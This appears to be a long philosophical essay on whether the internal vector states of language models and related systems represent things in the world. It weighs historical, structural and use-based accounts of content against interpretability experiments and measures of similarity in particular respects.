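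Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, supports the externalists in more detail. He grants that a model trained only to predict text probably has no mental states about the world, since it could do just as well on an artificial language whose words had no meaning. But he thinks the critics have applied a theory of how thoughts get their content when they needed a theory of how someone uses a word of an existing language, which is what models do.

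Grindrod uses two such accounts. Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who have dealings with the thing named, from its consumers, who only pick up information about it from others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" but can still use it to refer to Aristotle. A language model would be a consumer of every name. Ruth Millikan held that a word gets its meaning from a history in which speakers keep reproducing it because it serves a purpose for them and their hearers. In Grindrod's view, a large model reproduces words partly because of those purposes, since they shaped the patterns it learned. A program that just picks the most common next word does not capture those purposes.

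Both accounts have to deal with intention. Saul Kripke, who introduced the idea of chains of use, required each new speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did. Without that requirement, someone who called a pet aardvark "Napoleon" would be talking about the emperor. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice. Grindrod drops the requirement of intention and suggests that what follows in a conversation could settle which of two practices a word belongs to.

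Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this possibility. They argue that a speaker's intentions determine what an utterance means, and that language models' outputs mean nothing because the models have no such intentions. In their example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, but most people would still say that she has said something false. Her intention therefore fixed the meaning of "bat", even though her listeners had good reason to think she meant a cricket bat. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, when a model produces the same sentence, nothing could make it about either kind of bat. Readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it.

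Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise partly by claiming that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever bat the text is about. As with "bank", this is true only of the input embeddings. A model continuing a story about caves will be in a different state from one continuing a story about cricket, and will go on to mention wings rather than wickets. English already contains both words, each with its own history. The state that leads the model to write "bat" could determine which history its word continues, much as Sita's thought does. If that state is near others from stories about caves, this would help a researcher tell which of the two words the model is using. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that these vectors, too, could have many interpretations. That is true of the vectors taken alone, but the proposal takes its candidate interpretations from the history of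 the two words.

They also extend their argument to logical words, where conceptual role seemed strongest. An AND-gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it has the structure of conjunction, but it may just be part of an electrical panel. The symbol "and" expresses conjunction only if what it joins can be true or false. The circuit also fits two readings. It computes "and" if 1 stands for true, but "or" if 1 stands for false, because the output is then false only when both inputs are false. This is a serious problem for the view that internal role is sufficient for meaning, but less of one for Mandelkern and Linzen or for Grindrod, who never claimed that it was. They give the same answer to the case of English*, where the weights would be identical but the words would mean different things because they came from different communities.

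Søgaard argues for a sixth position, on which both language models and chatbots refer, partly through internal structure and partly through outside history. He thinks structure is the more natural explanation for colours, and chains of use for proper names. In response to Newman's objection, he argues that the match is not trivial, because cosine fixes the measure inside the network and a world model must, by definition, contain relations that people can interpret. This reply excludes arbitrary relations, but only by relying on people's understanding of what is being compared. Søgaard also distinguishes reference to things from "weak" reference to some other representation of them, such as a set of image vectors. He claims support from alignment experiments only for the weak kind.

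He argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a model so good at dialogue that training on feedback leaves its weights unchanged. On that view, the copy that went through this training would refer and its identical twin would not, which he finds absurd. The Twin Earth case makes the absurdity less obvious, because two identical networks in it refer to different liquids. If reference depends on history, identical copies with different histories may differ in reference, much as a banknote differs from a perfect forgery.

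His objection to relying on history alone is more persuasive. Two models might learn from the same text and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", though one has connected doors with slamming and the other with Benny. Their histories are the same, but the first has surely understood more, and a researcher could hope to find the difference in how each model's states relate to one another. However, someone can use a word to refer to a thing without understanding the word well. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, but his message is still about Peano, and it is false because of what Peano did not prove.

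## When the network itself uses distance

A researcher can calculate the distance between the states for "dog" and "animal" even if nothing in the network depends on it. If the network computed that distance and used the result, the distance would help explain what the network does, and there would be a stronger case that it settles what the states represent.

### Exploitation

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea holds that a structural correspondence grounds content only if the system exploits it, meaning that the system's use of the correspondence explains its success at a task. Williams applies this account to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025).

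The best-known example is the rat hippocampus, where each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in one particular place. Cells for adjacent places excite each other strongly, so the links between cells mirror the layout of the places. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain runs this network before the rat sets off and uses the links to find the shortest way to a goal. If the links stopped matching the layout, the rat would choose worse routes. The strength of a link is therefore a kind of nearness that the animal itself uses.

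Williams divides exploitation into two conditions, causal sensitivity and success relevance. Causal sensitivity requires later processing to respond to the internal relation. In an example he takes from Shea, neurons differ slightly in colour, and these differences mirror some relation among things in the environment. The colours still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to these differences. Similarly, the cosine between two states of a network may be easy to measure but have no effect.

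Success relevance requires the system's performance to depend on how well the internal relation matches the outside structure. Suppose the distances between a frog's neural states happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, and the frog's brain responds to the neural distances. If the asteroids drifted apart, the frog would still catch just as many flies, so this condition excludes the asteroids. It also excludes the spoon, the river and the Moon that Newman's objection allowed.

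A network's states can match the world without meeting this condition, even when the match is no coincidence. BERT's states for colour words modestly match the way people see colours. Williams suggests that the model may succeed because its states match the way people use colour words. The match with the colours would then be a side effect that arises because word use reflects how colours look.

### What an attention head computes

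Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads to pass information between tokens. Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that attention heads make the relations between embeddings exploitable. He contrasts them with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and compresses everything read so far into one hidden vector. A recurrent network has no operation, such as a dot product, for computing how two embeddings are related.

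Mallory calls a system of vectors "analogue" if its structure mirrors some structure in the world. This mirroring can be useful even if nothing compares the vectors, because a little noise in a vector causes only a small error in what it represents. He uses the term "structural representation" only when computations act on the relations between the vectors. By this standard, adding dimensions to a space adds nothing to what the relations represent until some operation responds to them.

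To see which relation a head responds to, let xᵢ and xⱼ be the vectors of two tokens as they enter the head, after any normalisation. The head multiplies xᵢ by a matrix W_Q to get a "query" and xⱼ by another matrix W_K to get a "key". The score is the dot product of the two:

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

The head divides the scores by a constant and turns them into weights that add up to 1, using the same exponential step that turns logits into probabilities. It then multiplies each xⱼ by a third matrix, multiplies each result by its weight, and passes the sum to token i. A higher score for token j gives it a larger share in what token i receives.

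The score equals the dot product of xᵢ and xⱼ if W_QᵀW_K is the identity matrix, but training doesn't require this. In an invented example, the vectors are (2, 0) for "dog", (2, 1) for "puppy" and (0, 2) for "barks". In head A, W_Q and W_K are both the identity. In head B, the query is the second entry of a vector and the key is the first.

| Query from, key from | Cosine similarity | Score in head A | Score in head B |
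|---|---|---|---|
| "puppy", "dog" | 0.89 | 4 | 2 |
| "dog", "puppy" | 0.89 | 4 | 0 |
| "barks", "dog" | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| "dog", "barks" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Many language models compute scores only from a token to itself and earlier tokens. The table gives both directions for comparison.)

The states for "barks" and "dog" are at right angles, yet head B gives them its highest score, as a head that links verbs to their subjects might. Its scores also depend on which state attends to which, so the objection that distance is symmetric while inference is not doesn't apply to attention.

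Attention scores also survive the change of coordinates that undermined cosine similarity. If we replace every x with Dx, and W_Q and W_K with W_QD⁻¹ and W_KD⁻¹, the score becomes

(W_QD⁻¹Dxᵢ)ᵀ(W_KD⁻¹Dxⱼ) = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ),

which is what it was before. Tripling the first entry of each vector raises the cosine between "dog" and "puppy" from 0.89 to 0.99, but once the weights compensate, every score in the table stays the same.

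The argument from stretching therefore does not refute the view that content depends on the relations a network computes. But these relations are not nearness in the usual sense. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, computes 1,024 scores for a pair of tokens, one per head, and none of them has to agree with the cosine similarity a researcher would measure. "Dog" may be close to "barks" for one head and to "puppy" for another.

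The queries and keys inside each head can also change without affecting the attention weights. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves the scores the same but can change the cosine between any two keys. Adding the same vector to every key shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount. This leaves the weights the same because they depend only on the differences between those scores, so scores of 4 and 2 give the same weights as 14 and 12. A researcher who compares keys by cosine similarity therefore faces the same coordinate problem as before.

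Mallory's contrast with recurrent networks is slightly overstated. A recurrent network could learn to compute the distance between two numbers a and b in its hidden state using two ReLU units, because ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) = |a − b|. Attention makes comparison a standard step, but in either design a particular comparison may not affect the output. For example, an attention head may give a token a large weight and add a vector that later layers don't use.

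A score that affects the output also doesn't have to concern anything outside the text. A head might link each closing bracket to the bracket that opened it, which would help the model write correct code. This relation passes the test of causal sensitivity and contributes to success, but it matches a relation between characters on a page, so that is what it represents, if it represents anything.

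### Tests of vectors and tests of distance

Williams's main evidence of causal sensitivity is an experiment that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick published in 2024. They gave language models prompts that answered "Paris" for the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the models added a vector to the state, changing the output it led to from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The experimenters extracted this vector and added it to states from other prompts. A state that would have led to "China" led to "Beijing" instead, and one that would have led to "Somalia" led to "Mogadishu".

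Often the addition did not change the answer but moved the right city up the ranking. In 37% of cases it had no effect, though the failure rate was lower for other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense. This early result shows that some models turned countries into capitals by roughly the same step, whatever the country, but not that they compared two states. Williams also suggests, as speculation, that a network could compute the offset from "France" to "Paris" and then apply it to "Poland". Even then, the network would be using an offset, not a distance. He leaves open whether networks respond to distance more generally.

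Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) have since tested the role of geometry more directly in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day is four days after Monday. They averaged the states for each answer at layer 28 and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, which for days of the week forms a loop. They fitted another curve to the model's output probabilities. It also forms a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to the days next to it. They then calculated how well distances between states predicted distances between outputs, measuring the distances between states first along their curve and then in a straight line.

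| Task | Correlation, measured along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| letters of the alphabet | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Next, the experimenters replaced the model's state with a series of 50 points on a path from one answer to another. When the path followed the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday in order, but when it went straight across, the probability jumped between days that are not adjacent. On average over the four tasks, the outputs strayed about 2.8 times as far from the model's normal range on the straight path as on the curved one. The experimenters also searched for states that would move the output smoothly through its normal range, and these states lay closer to the curve than the straight path did.

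This is good evidence that a state's position on the curve affects the output, and that straight-line distance is a poor guide to that effect. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise concludes that controlling a model's behaviour requires following the curved arrangement of its states. But neither conclusion implies that the network computes distances between those states. In the weekday experiment, each run of the model had one state at the place where the researchers intervened, and the output depended on that state. The Monday and Thursday states came from separate runs, so the distance between them had no effect on the output of either run.

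Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. Here the match between states and "behaviour" is weaker evidence, because they calculated the behaviour from the distances between the network's states and the average state for each position of the car. The frames the network produced are more convincing, because following the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, whereas the straight path gave blurred frames and then a sudden jump.

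*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compares distances between tokens' states with differences in the model's predictions, layer by layer. In later layers, the angles between states begin to predict how the outputs differ. The paper therefore proposes that intervening on angles should work in these layers but not in earlier ones. Such an intervention is needed because, as *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) points out, finding structure in a model's states does not establish that the model uses it.

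Interventions on the distance between two states are difficult to interpret because a researcher has to move at least one of the states, and its new position might cause the effect. A researcher could control for this by moving both states by the same vector, which leaves the Euclidean distance between them unchanged. A process that responds only to that distance should then give the same result as before. Attention allows a cleaner test because a researcher can overwrite an attention score without changing either token's vector.

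### Poland moves its capital

Success relevance raises a different difficulty, because people can describe a language model's task in more than one way. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so for a while most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model trained before the move also answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people will write next.

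Following Shea, Williams chooses between these tasks by looking at the system's history. An outcome counts as success if outcomes of that kind helped create or preserve the behaviour through evolution, the individual's survival or learning from feedback. By this standard, a frog that snaps up a small dark pellet has failed, because catching food is what preserved the habit.

For a language model, the relevant history is its training. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token, so it strengthens the tendency to produce a false sentence if that sentence is common in the training text. "Warsaw" counts as a success at this stage because the model's task is to predict text.

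Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that this network scores highly. If people reject some answers because they are false, truth has helped shape the model's behaviour, so the task now includes getting the facts right and the answer "Warsaw" is a failure. Two models with the same states and the same answer can therefore differ in whether that answer is correct, because they were trained to different standards.

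Human feedback may not make truth the standard. Raters who had not heard that the capital had moved would also prefer "Warsaw", so the training might equally reward naming whatever raters believe to be the capital, which is the disjunction problem again. A supporter can reply that raters preferred "Warsaw" before the move because it was the capital, and that their belief was only an intermediate cause. That is plausible where raters know the facts or look them up. Where they share a mistake, such as thinking that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the training rewards the mistake as strongly as it would reward the truth. Feedback that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests, avoids this problem for the tasks it covers.

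The task also does not determine which correspondence the model uses. Williams points out that a model trained only to predict text might still use a correspondence with real geography. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capital and adjust its answer away from the truth. Or it could rely entirely on which country and city names tend to occur together.

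Williams proposes an experiment to decide between these mechanisms. It relies on cases where real capitals and common pairings may differ, such as Australia, which people may mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria, which they may mention more often with Lagos than with Abuja. A researcher could alter a layer's geometry to match either the real capitals or the common pairings more closely, and see which change improves performance more. Performance is measured by how accurately the model predicts text if it has only been pre-trained, and by how many of its answers are true if it has been trained on human feedback.

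Williams discusses a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues that offers partial evidence that a network uses distance. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the states of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Pushing a state away from the city's true coordinates made the models much worse at saying which country it was in, while pushing it towards them helped only slightly. Williams objects that these models had only learned to predict text, so the experimenters should have measured the models' predictions rather than the accuracy of their answers. Chen and colleagues also didn't test any rival correspondence, such as one with patterns in the text.

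Klein's *What do Language Models Model?* (2025) defends the rival view that these systems model the text they learned from. His argument relies mainly on what the transformer architecture can compute, so it would not replace the experiment. We would still want to know whether a given model's success depends on its match with a given set of facts or with the text.

### Coelho Mollo and Millière

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) are more confident that some language models have states about the world. For a state to be about a thing, they require that it carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long, indirect chain, and that it was selected for carrying that information. As in other theories that appeal to function, selection gives the state a function it can fail to perform.

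They think the first condition is easy to meet, because the people who wrote the training text live in the world it describes. Most of us know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but our thoughts are still about uranium.

For the second condition, they distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions that prediction can serve. If judges rank pairs of answers purely by how true they are, and training makes the preferred answers more probable, then internal states that help produce true answers persist because of the information they carry.

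More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pre-training can sometimes be enough for grounding. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a network can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in records of Othello games. Researchers found directions in its representation space that encode whether each square is empty, "mine" or "yours". When they switched a square from "yours" to "mine" in the network's states, its predictions changed to match the altered board. Games have fixed rules and a clear set of legal moves, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this kind of grounding only in limited domains.

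Grindrod objects that pre-training produces most of a model's abilities, so it would be odd if a relatively marginal step like fine-tuning made the difference between having content and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a state can have content in a very simple system and lack it in an impressive one, so a step that adds little ability may still introduce a new standard of success. This reply is fair, but it leaves a question about states that pre-training created and fine-tuning hardly changed. Their account needs fine-tuning to have selected those states rather than just left them in place.

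Distance has almost no role in this account. In one thought experiment, an untrained network's random weights happen to equal those of a fully trained model, so the two have the same distances and attention scores. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained network's states still represent nothing, because it has no history that makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even a short period of training could start to give its states content.

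Søgaard found a similar difference between identical networks absurd, but Williams's account also takes standards of success from training and has the same consequence. On either account, even a relation that a network computes and relies on grounds content only if the network has the right history.

### Systems that compare vectors directly

Some systems, such as CLIP, use nearness much more explicitly than a language model does. CLIP learns by making the vectors of matching pictures and captions more similar and those of other pairs less similar. To choose a caption for a picture, it picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. Since this cosine is the system's output, no function-preserving transformation can change it. CLIP therefore easily passes the test of causal sensitivity.

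Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP's states refer to things in the world. Its training rewards only matching pictures with captions correctly, with no obvious pressure to track anything beyond what the matching requires. This seems too strict given what they say about Othello-GPT, whose training also rewarded only correct predictions. If tracking the board is an efficient way to predict moves, tracking dogs may be an efficient way to match pictures of dogs with captions about them. Both sides of this dispute have to ask what the nearness helped CLIP do in training.

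Many search tools work in a similar way. They turn a question into a vector, find the stored passages whose vectors are nearest, and pass those passages to a language model. Since the search succeeds to the extent that near passages are relevant, there is a good case that nearness in such a system represents relevance. But relevance is a relation between a question and a text, and it would take a further argument to show that the vector of a passage about Paris is itself about the city.

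### Models that see and act

Williams's worry about success applies to models whose inputs, outputs and training are almost entirely text. Many leading chatbots now take images, search the web and run code, so as whole systems they are no longer confined to text. The worry still applies to text-only models, including Llama 3.1 8B and BERT, which provided much of the evidence about distances. It also applies to models that turn passages into vectors for search.

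Adding a camera or a robot body to a language model does not automatically remove the worry. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller moves the robot. The developers did not train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so its states gained no new function. The same holds for systems that attach an image encoder to a language model with fixed weights. By this reasoning, giving a trained chatbot a web browser would not change what its states represent, but it might change them to train the chatbot further on whether it had booked a flight.

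Training of this kind is now more common in robotics. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from a combination of images, instructions and records of movement. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot bring about a particular result in the world. The post also raises two new questions. One is which part of a system has the content when the system combines several models with a memory and tools. The other is whether a model with such an unusual history might track features of the world for which people have no concepts. If so, labelling a state that tracks such a feature with the nearest English word would be wrong, however near the word was.

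A robot's internal states can carry information about physical distance without the distance between those states matching it in a simple way. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that MolmoBot, a robot model, encodes the distance to its target along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for short range and one for long range. The straight-line distance between two of its states reflects both codes and everything else the states encode. To find out whether the robot relies on either code when reaching, a researcher would have to change that code and watch where the arm goes.

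## What respect-relative representation would require

MolmoBot encodes the distance to its target along two directions, so a researcher who wants to read that distance from a state should measure along those directions and ignore the others. The same restriction might rescue part of the inference from nearness to content. Goodman objected to claims of overall similarity because things are alike only in particular respects. On a more careful proposal, a state represents a thing only in a specified respect, so one state might represent a viper's size and another how dangerous it is. As a schema:

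State v represents thing x in respect r if certain conditions hold.

The conditions are still blank. Closeness in one respect is the natural candidate, and it needs a distance that can single out a respect.

### Distance in one respect

One formula covers many such distances:

d_r(u, v)² = (u − v)ᵀM_r(u − v)

Here u and v are two states, and M_r is a square matrix of weights for the respect r. M_r must never make the result negative. If M_r is the identity matrix, d_r is Euclidean distance. A larger weight on a direction makes differences along it count more, and a weight of zero removes them. Whitening sets M_r to Σ⁻¹.

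Suppose each state has two entries, one for an animal's size and one for how dangerous it is to people. The mouse is at (1, 1), the viper at (2, 9) and the elephant at (10, 7). The matrix M_size has a 1 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the matrix M_danger has a 1 in its bottom-right corner and zeros elsewhere.

| Pair | Distance in size | Distance in danger | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
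| viper and mouse | 1 | 8 | 8.06 |
| viper and elephant | 8 | 2 | 8.25 |
| mouse and elephant | 9 | 6 | 10.82 |

The viper is nearest to the mouse in size and nearest to the elephant in danger. When size and danger have equal weights, the mouse is slightly nearer overall. If size has weight w and danger has weight 1 − w, the viper's squared distance is 64 − 63w to the mouse and 4 + 60w to the elephant, so the elephant is nearer when w is below about 0.49.

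Two states at distance zero in one respect can still differ in others. A hamster at (2, 1) is at distance 0 from the viper in size, but a network that also used the second entry would treat them very differently.

### Scales between opposites

In real embeddings, a single entry rarely stands for size, so researchers have to find a direction for it. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) did this with GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector. They subtracted each of the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge", then averaged the nine differences to get a vector s. An animal's position on the size scale is the dot product of its vector with s, divided by the length of s. In the formula, this makes M_size equal to ssᵀ/‖s‖², which removes every component perpendicular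 to s. Unlike a distance, the difference between two animals' positions has a sign, so it shows which animal is bigger.

They compared these positions with people's ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size, with 25 raters for each. The median correlation was 0.47, and the range was from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain most of the shortfall, because the average ratings from two halves of a group typically correlated at 0.94.

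When Grand and colleagues used only one end of a scale, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation fell to 0.06. Measuring each word's distance from that end did even worse. So a word's closeness to "big" barely predicts the size of the thing it names, while the difference between "big" and "small" is much more informative. This is probably because the two words share many properties unrelated to size, such as being common adjectives, and subtracting one from the other cancels these out.

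### Similarity under a named condition

Newer methods let a user name the respect of comparison in ordinary words. *CASE* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) gives the example of two sentences about tennis players, one in an orange dress and one in a grey uniform. On a scale from 1 to 5, the sentences score 1 for similarity in the colour of the dress and 5 for similarity in the name of the game.

To measure this, the method uses a language model to turn the condition, here "color of the dress", into two vectors, each taking account of one of the sentences. It subtracts from each the vector that the condition has on its own, applies a small network trained on similarity ratings, and measures the cosine between the two results. For the best of six encoders, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.38 without the small network and 0.75 with it. Another encoder reached 0.80 when Zhang and colleagues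 trained the encoder too. In the tennis example, the small network lowered the cosine for colour from 0.48 to 0.25 and raised the cosine for the game from 0.62 to 0.97.

The simplest version of the small network multiplies every vector by a matrix W, which amounts to using WᵀW as the matrix of weights. This version did nearly as well, at 0.74. But W is the same for every condition, so it cannot select colour in one case and the game in the other. The encoder does that when it processes the words of the condition, which change the vectors. *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (2026) takes a related approach to finding images. It uses text to control how the embeddings change, whereas the rival adapters it describes need a separate model for each attribute.

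In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million human judgements for a similar test with images. People saw three images and chose the one that differed most in a named aspect, such as lighting or pose. A system's score is the chance that its choice matches that of a randomly chosen rater.

| Who or what makes the choice | Agreement with a random rater |
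|---|---|
| random guessing | 33.3% |
| DreamSim, a measure that ignores the named aspect | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best system not trained on these judgements | 58.4% |
| the best model that Wang and colleagues trained | about 64.7% |
| another random rater | 67.5% |

A model can score higher than the last row. If three of five people choose one image and two choose another, two random votes agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52), but a system that picks the majority's choice agrees with 60% of the votes. The trained model therefore probably has more than 2.8 points of room to improve. The model also doesn't fully separate the respects. When the aspect is the number of objects, it rates a picture of two ducks as more similar to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things.

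Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019), in *Context Matters*, changed the training text instead of naming a respect. They trained one set of word vectors on Wikipedia articles about nature and another on articles about transport, then compared cosines between ten animal words with people's ratings of how similar the animals were. The correlation was 0.71 for the nature vectors, 0.10 for the transport vectors, and 0.15 for vectors trained on all of Wikipedia. The difference was smaller for vehicles, at 0.71 for the transport vectors and 0.58 for the nature vectors.

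The context of the training text evidently affects which similarities a space reflects. But nature is a subject matter rather than a respect in which things can be similar, and this comparison does not show whether the nature vectors fit people's ratings because of size, habitat or something else. In a further experiment, Iordan and colleagues weighted relevant features in a general space. This improved its predictions, but they were still less accurate than those of the spaces trained on one context.

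### Who chooses the respect?

In most of these studies, a researcher or user chose the respect in which things were compared, and Iordan and colleagues chose the texts that shaped the space. These choices are fine for measuring similarity. But if the respect is part of a state's content, an interpreter who chooses it supplies part of that content. A respect-relative account of grounding therefore needs the network or its history to determine which respects count.

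Even for one respect, the choice of words matters. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), a preprint of the same study, reports how well the nine word-pair differences behind each scale agree. On average, a difference had a cosine of only 0.53 with the mean of the other eight, an angle of nearly 60 degrees. Differences for separate features agreed much less (0.10), so the scales are not arbitrary, but "huge" minus "little" and "large" minus "tiny" point in noticeably different directions.

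A scale drawn between two words also depends on the coordinates. In the animal example, suppose the line from "small" to "big" is (1, 1), because big things in the training texts tend to be dangerous. The elephant then scores 10 + 7 = 17 and the viper 2 + 9 = 11. If we triple the second entry of every vector and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, the line becomes (1, 3). The elephant now scores 10 + 63 = 73 and the viper 2 + 81 = 83, so the viper ranks as bigger, even though the network's outputs are unchanged.

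The result is different if (1, 1) is a set of weights that the next layer applies to the states. Tripling the second entry of the states then changes the weights to (1, 1/3) to compensate, so the scores stay at 17 and 11. In general, if w holds the weights that later processing applies, M_r = wwᵀ gives a distance that no function-preserving transformation can change. This is a good reason to look for respects in what the network does with its states rather than in lines between words.

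Naming a respect in words doesn't fully specify it either. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, examined an earlier set of similarity ratings for sentences. When sentences are compared by the number of people they mention, one rater may count 2 and 3 as similar because they are close, while another counts them as dissimilar because they are unequal. These two comparisons need different distances. On a number line, 2 is much nearer to 3 than to 9, but if each number is a vector with a 1 in its own entry and zeros elsewhere, 2 is equally far from both.

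Zhang and colleagues decided that their revised ratings should treat equal numbers as similar and unequal numbers as dissimilar. They judged 69 of 300 sampled original ratings to be inaccurate. The revised ratings, which *CASE* used for training, average the human ratings with ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The standard for similarity "in number" therefore came partly from a rule and partly from two other models.

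Readable labels can't remove the need for a choice. Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, redescribe a vector by its similarity to concepts taken from Wikipedia's categories. They point out that one could instead name each entry of the vector after a random English word. The result would be readable and support the same classifications, but it would explain nothing about the model.

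Their own labels passed a harder test, in which people saw only the top three concepts for a text and had to say which of two classes it belonged to. The people agreed with a classifier that used the original vectors in 65% to 85% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of classifier. The labels therefore carry information about the vectors. But the list of concepts came from Wikipedia's categories rather than from the model, so it could not include a respect that those categories leave out.

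### Must a direction for size already represent size?

Suppose a state represents a viper's size because of its position along a direction w. This explanation seems to assume that w already represents size, which leads to the regress that Fodor and Lepore found in the axes of Churchland's space.

The best reply is that w doesn't have to represent anything. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and eventually switches off the heating. The strip's curvature carries information about temperature, but no other part of the thermostat has to represent that curvature stands for temperature. The strip only has to be connected to the switch. Similarly, suppose a network assigns animals to cages by applying the weights w to each state and choosing a larger cage when the result is higher. Training preserved these weights because the animals then fitted their cages. The weights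 are part of the mechanism that uses the state, so they don't need an interpretation of their own, and the regress stops.

Researchers can test this reply by moving states along w and checking whether the assigned cages get larger while other outputs stay the same. They could also move states in directions perpendicular to w, which should leave the cages unchanged if the choice depends only on w. These tests identify the direction the network uses, but not always the respect. As with the parcels, w might track either size or weight if the two always went together in training. Other uses of w could help to decide between them. Size is the better candidate if w also determines which gate an animal can pass through, and weight is the better candidate if w also determines which bridge will hold it.

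The way a network uses its states may identify a respect that has no English name. A network that decides how many keepers should accompany an animal might apply the weights (1, 1) to the states in the example, counting size and danger equally. The elephant would score 17 and the viper 11 on a scale we might call formidability, though the training data need not contain a word for it.

Appealing to use weakens the proposal that respect-specific nearness grounds content. The weights define d_r, but they count as weights for size because of their role in a task and in the network's success at it, so the distance reflects a respect that use has already fixed. GloVe has no such use of its own, because nothing in it processes the vectors after training. Only the people who draw a line from "small" to "big" use it to compare sizes.

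### Values and mistakes

The formula gives only differences between states, which is why the distances between the parcel states fitted two sets of values in kilograms. But a state that represents the viper's danger has to represent how dangerous the viper is, so the schema needs another term:

State v represents thing x as having value a in respect r.

A state that represents x as having the value a is correct if x has that value and incorrect otherwise. Assigning a value requires a zero point and a unit as well as a direction, or at least a rule for which things a given position fits. The network's use of the state may supply such a rule. Suppose a position of 5 leads the network to choose a cage for animals between one and two metres long, and training preserved that link because such animals fitted. The network then makes a mistake when it puts a three-metre animal at 5.

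Without a rule of this kind, a poor match is hard to interpret. The correlation for cities by cost was −0.15. GloVe's vectors might misrepresent the cost of cities, not represent it at all, or contain good information about it along a different direction from the one Grand and colleagues chose. Only the first would be an error in the vectors, but the correlation is consistent with all three.

The formula also returns a number for things that have no value in the respect being measured. Grand and colleagues excluded combinations such as first names by temperature because nobody describes names that way, but the dot product would still have ranked the names from cold to hot. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in a condition about the colour of a bull in two sentences, only one of which gave the colour. An account of content has to allow for states that represent nothing in a given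 respect, but a distance measure always returns a value.

### Giere's respects and Isaac's causes

A value in a respect doesn't determine which thing has it. The position (2, 9) fits every small, dangerous animal, so the schema needs a separate condition that links v to x. Philosophers have proposed very different conditions.

Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, held that scientific models are similar to the systems they represent in specified respects and to specified degrees. A model of a pendulum might match a real pendulum's period to within 1% and ignore the colour of its weight. This account meets Goodman's demand for a respect and adds a required degree of closeness. It works well for science because scientists specify the respects and decide which pendulum the model is about.

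But then similarity is not what makes the model represent that pendulum. *Scientific representation*, a paper that argues against accounts based on similarity or isomorphism, distinguishes the means of representation from what constitutes it. A walker can learn the shape of an island from a map by means of their similar outlines, but that similarity doesn't constitute the representation, because the map would not represent another island that had the same outline. The paper also objects to theories that treat scientists' purposes as inessential. A neural network has no scientist inside it to choose a respect or a target. If the researcher who studies the network chooses them, the interpreter is again supplying the content.

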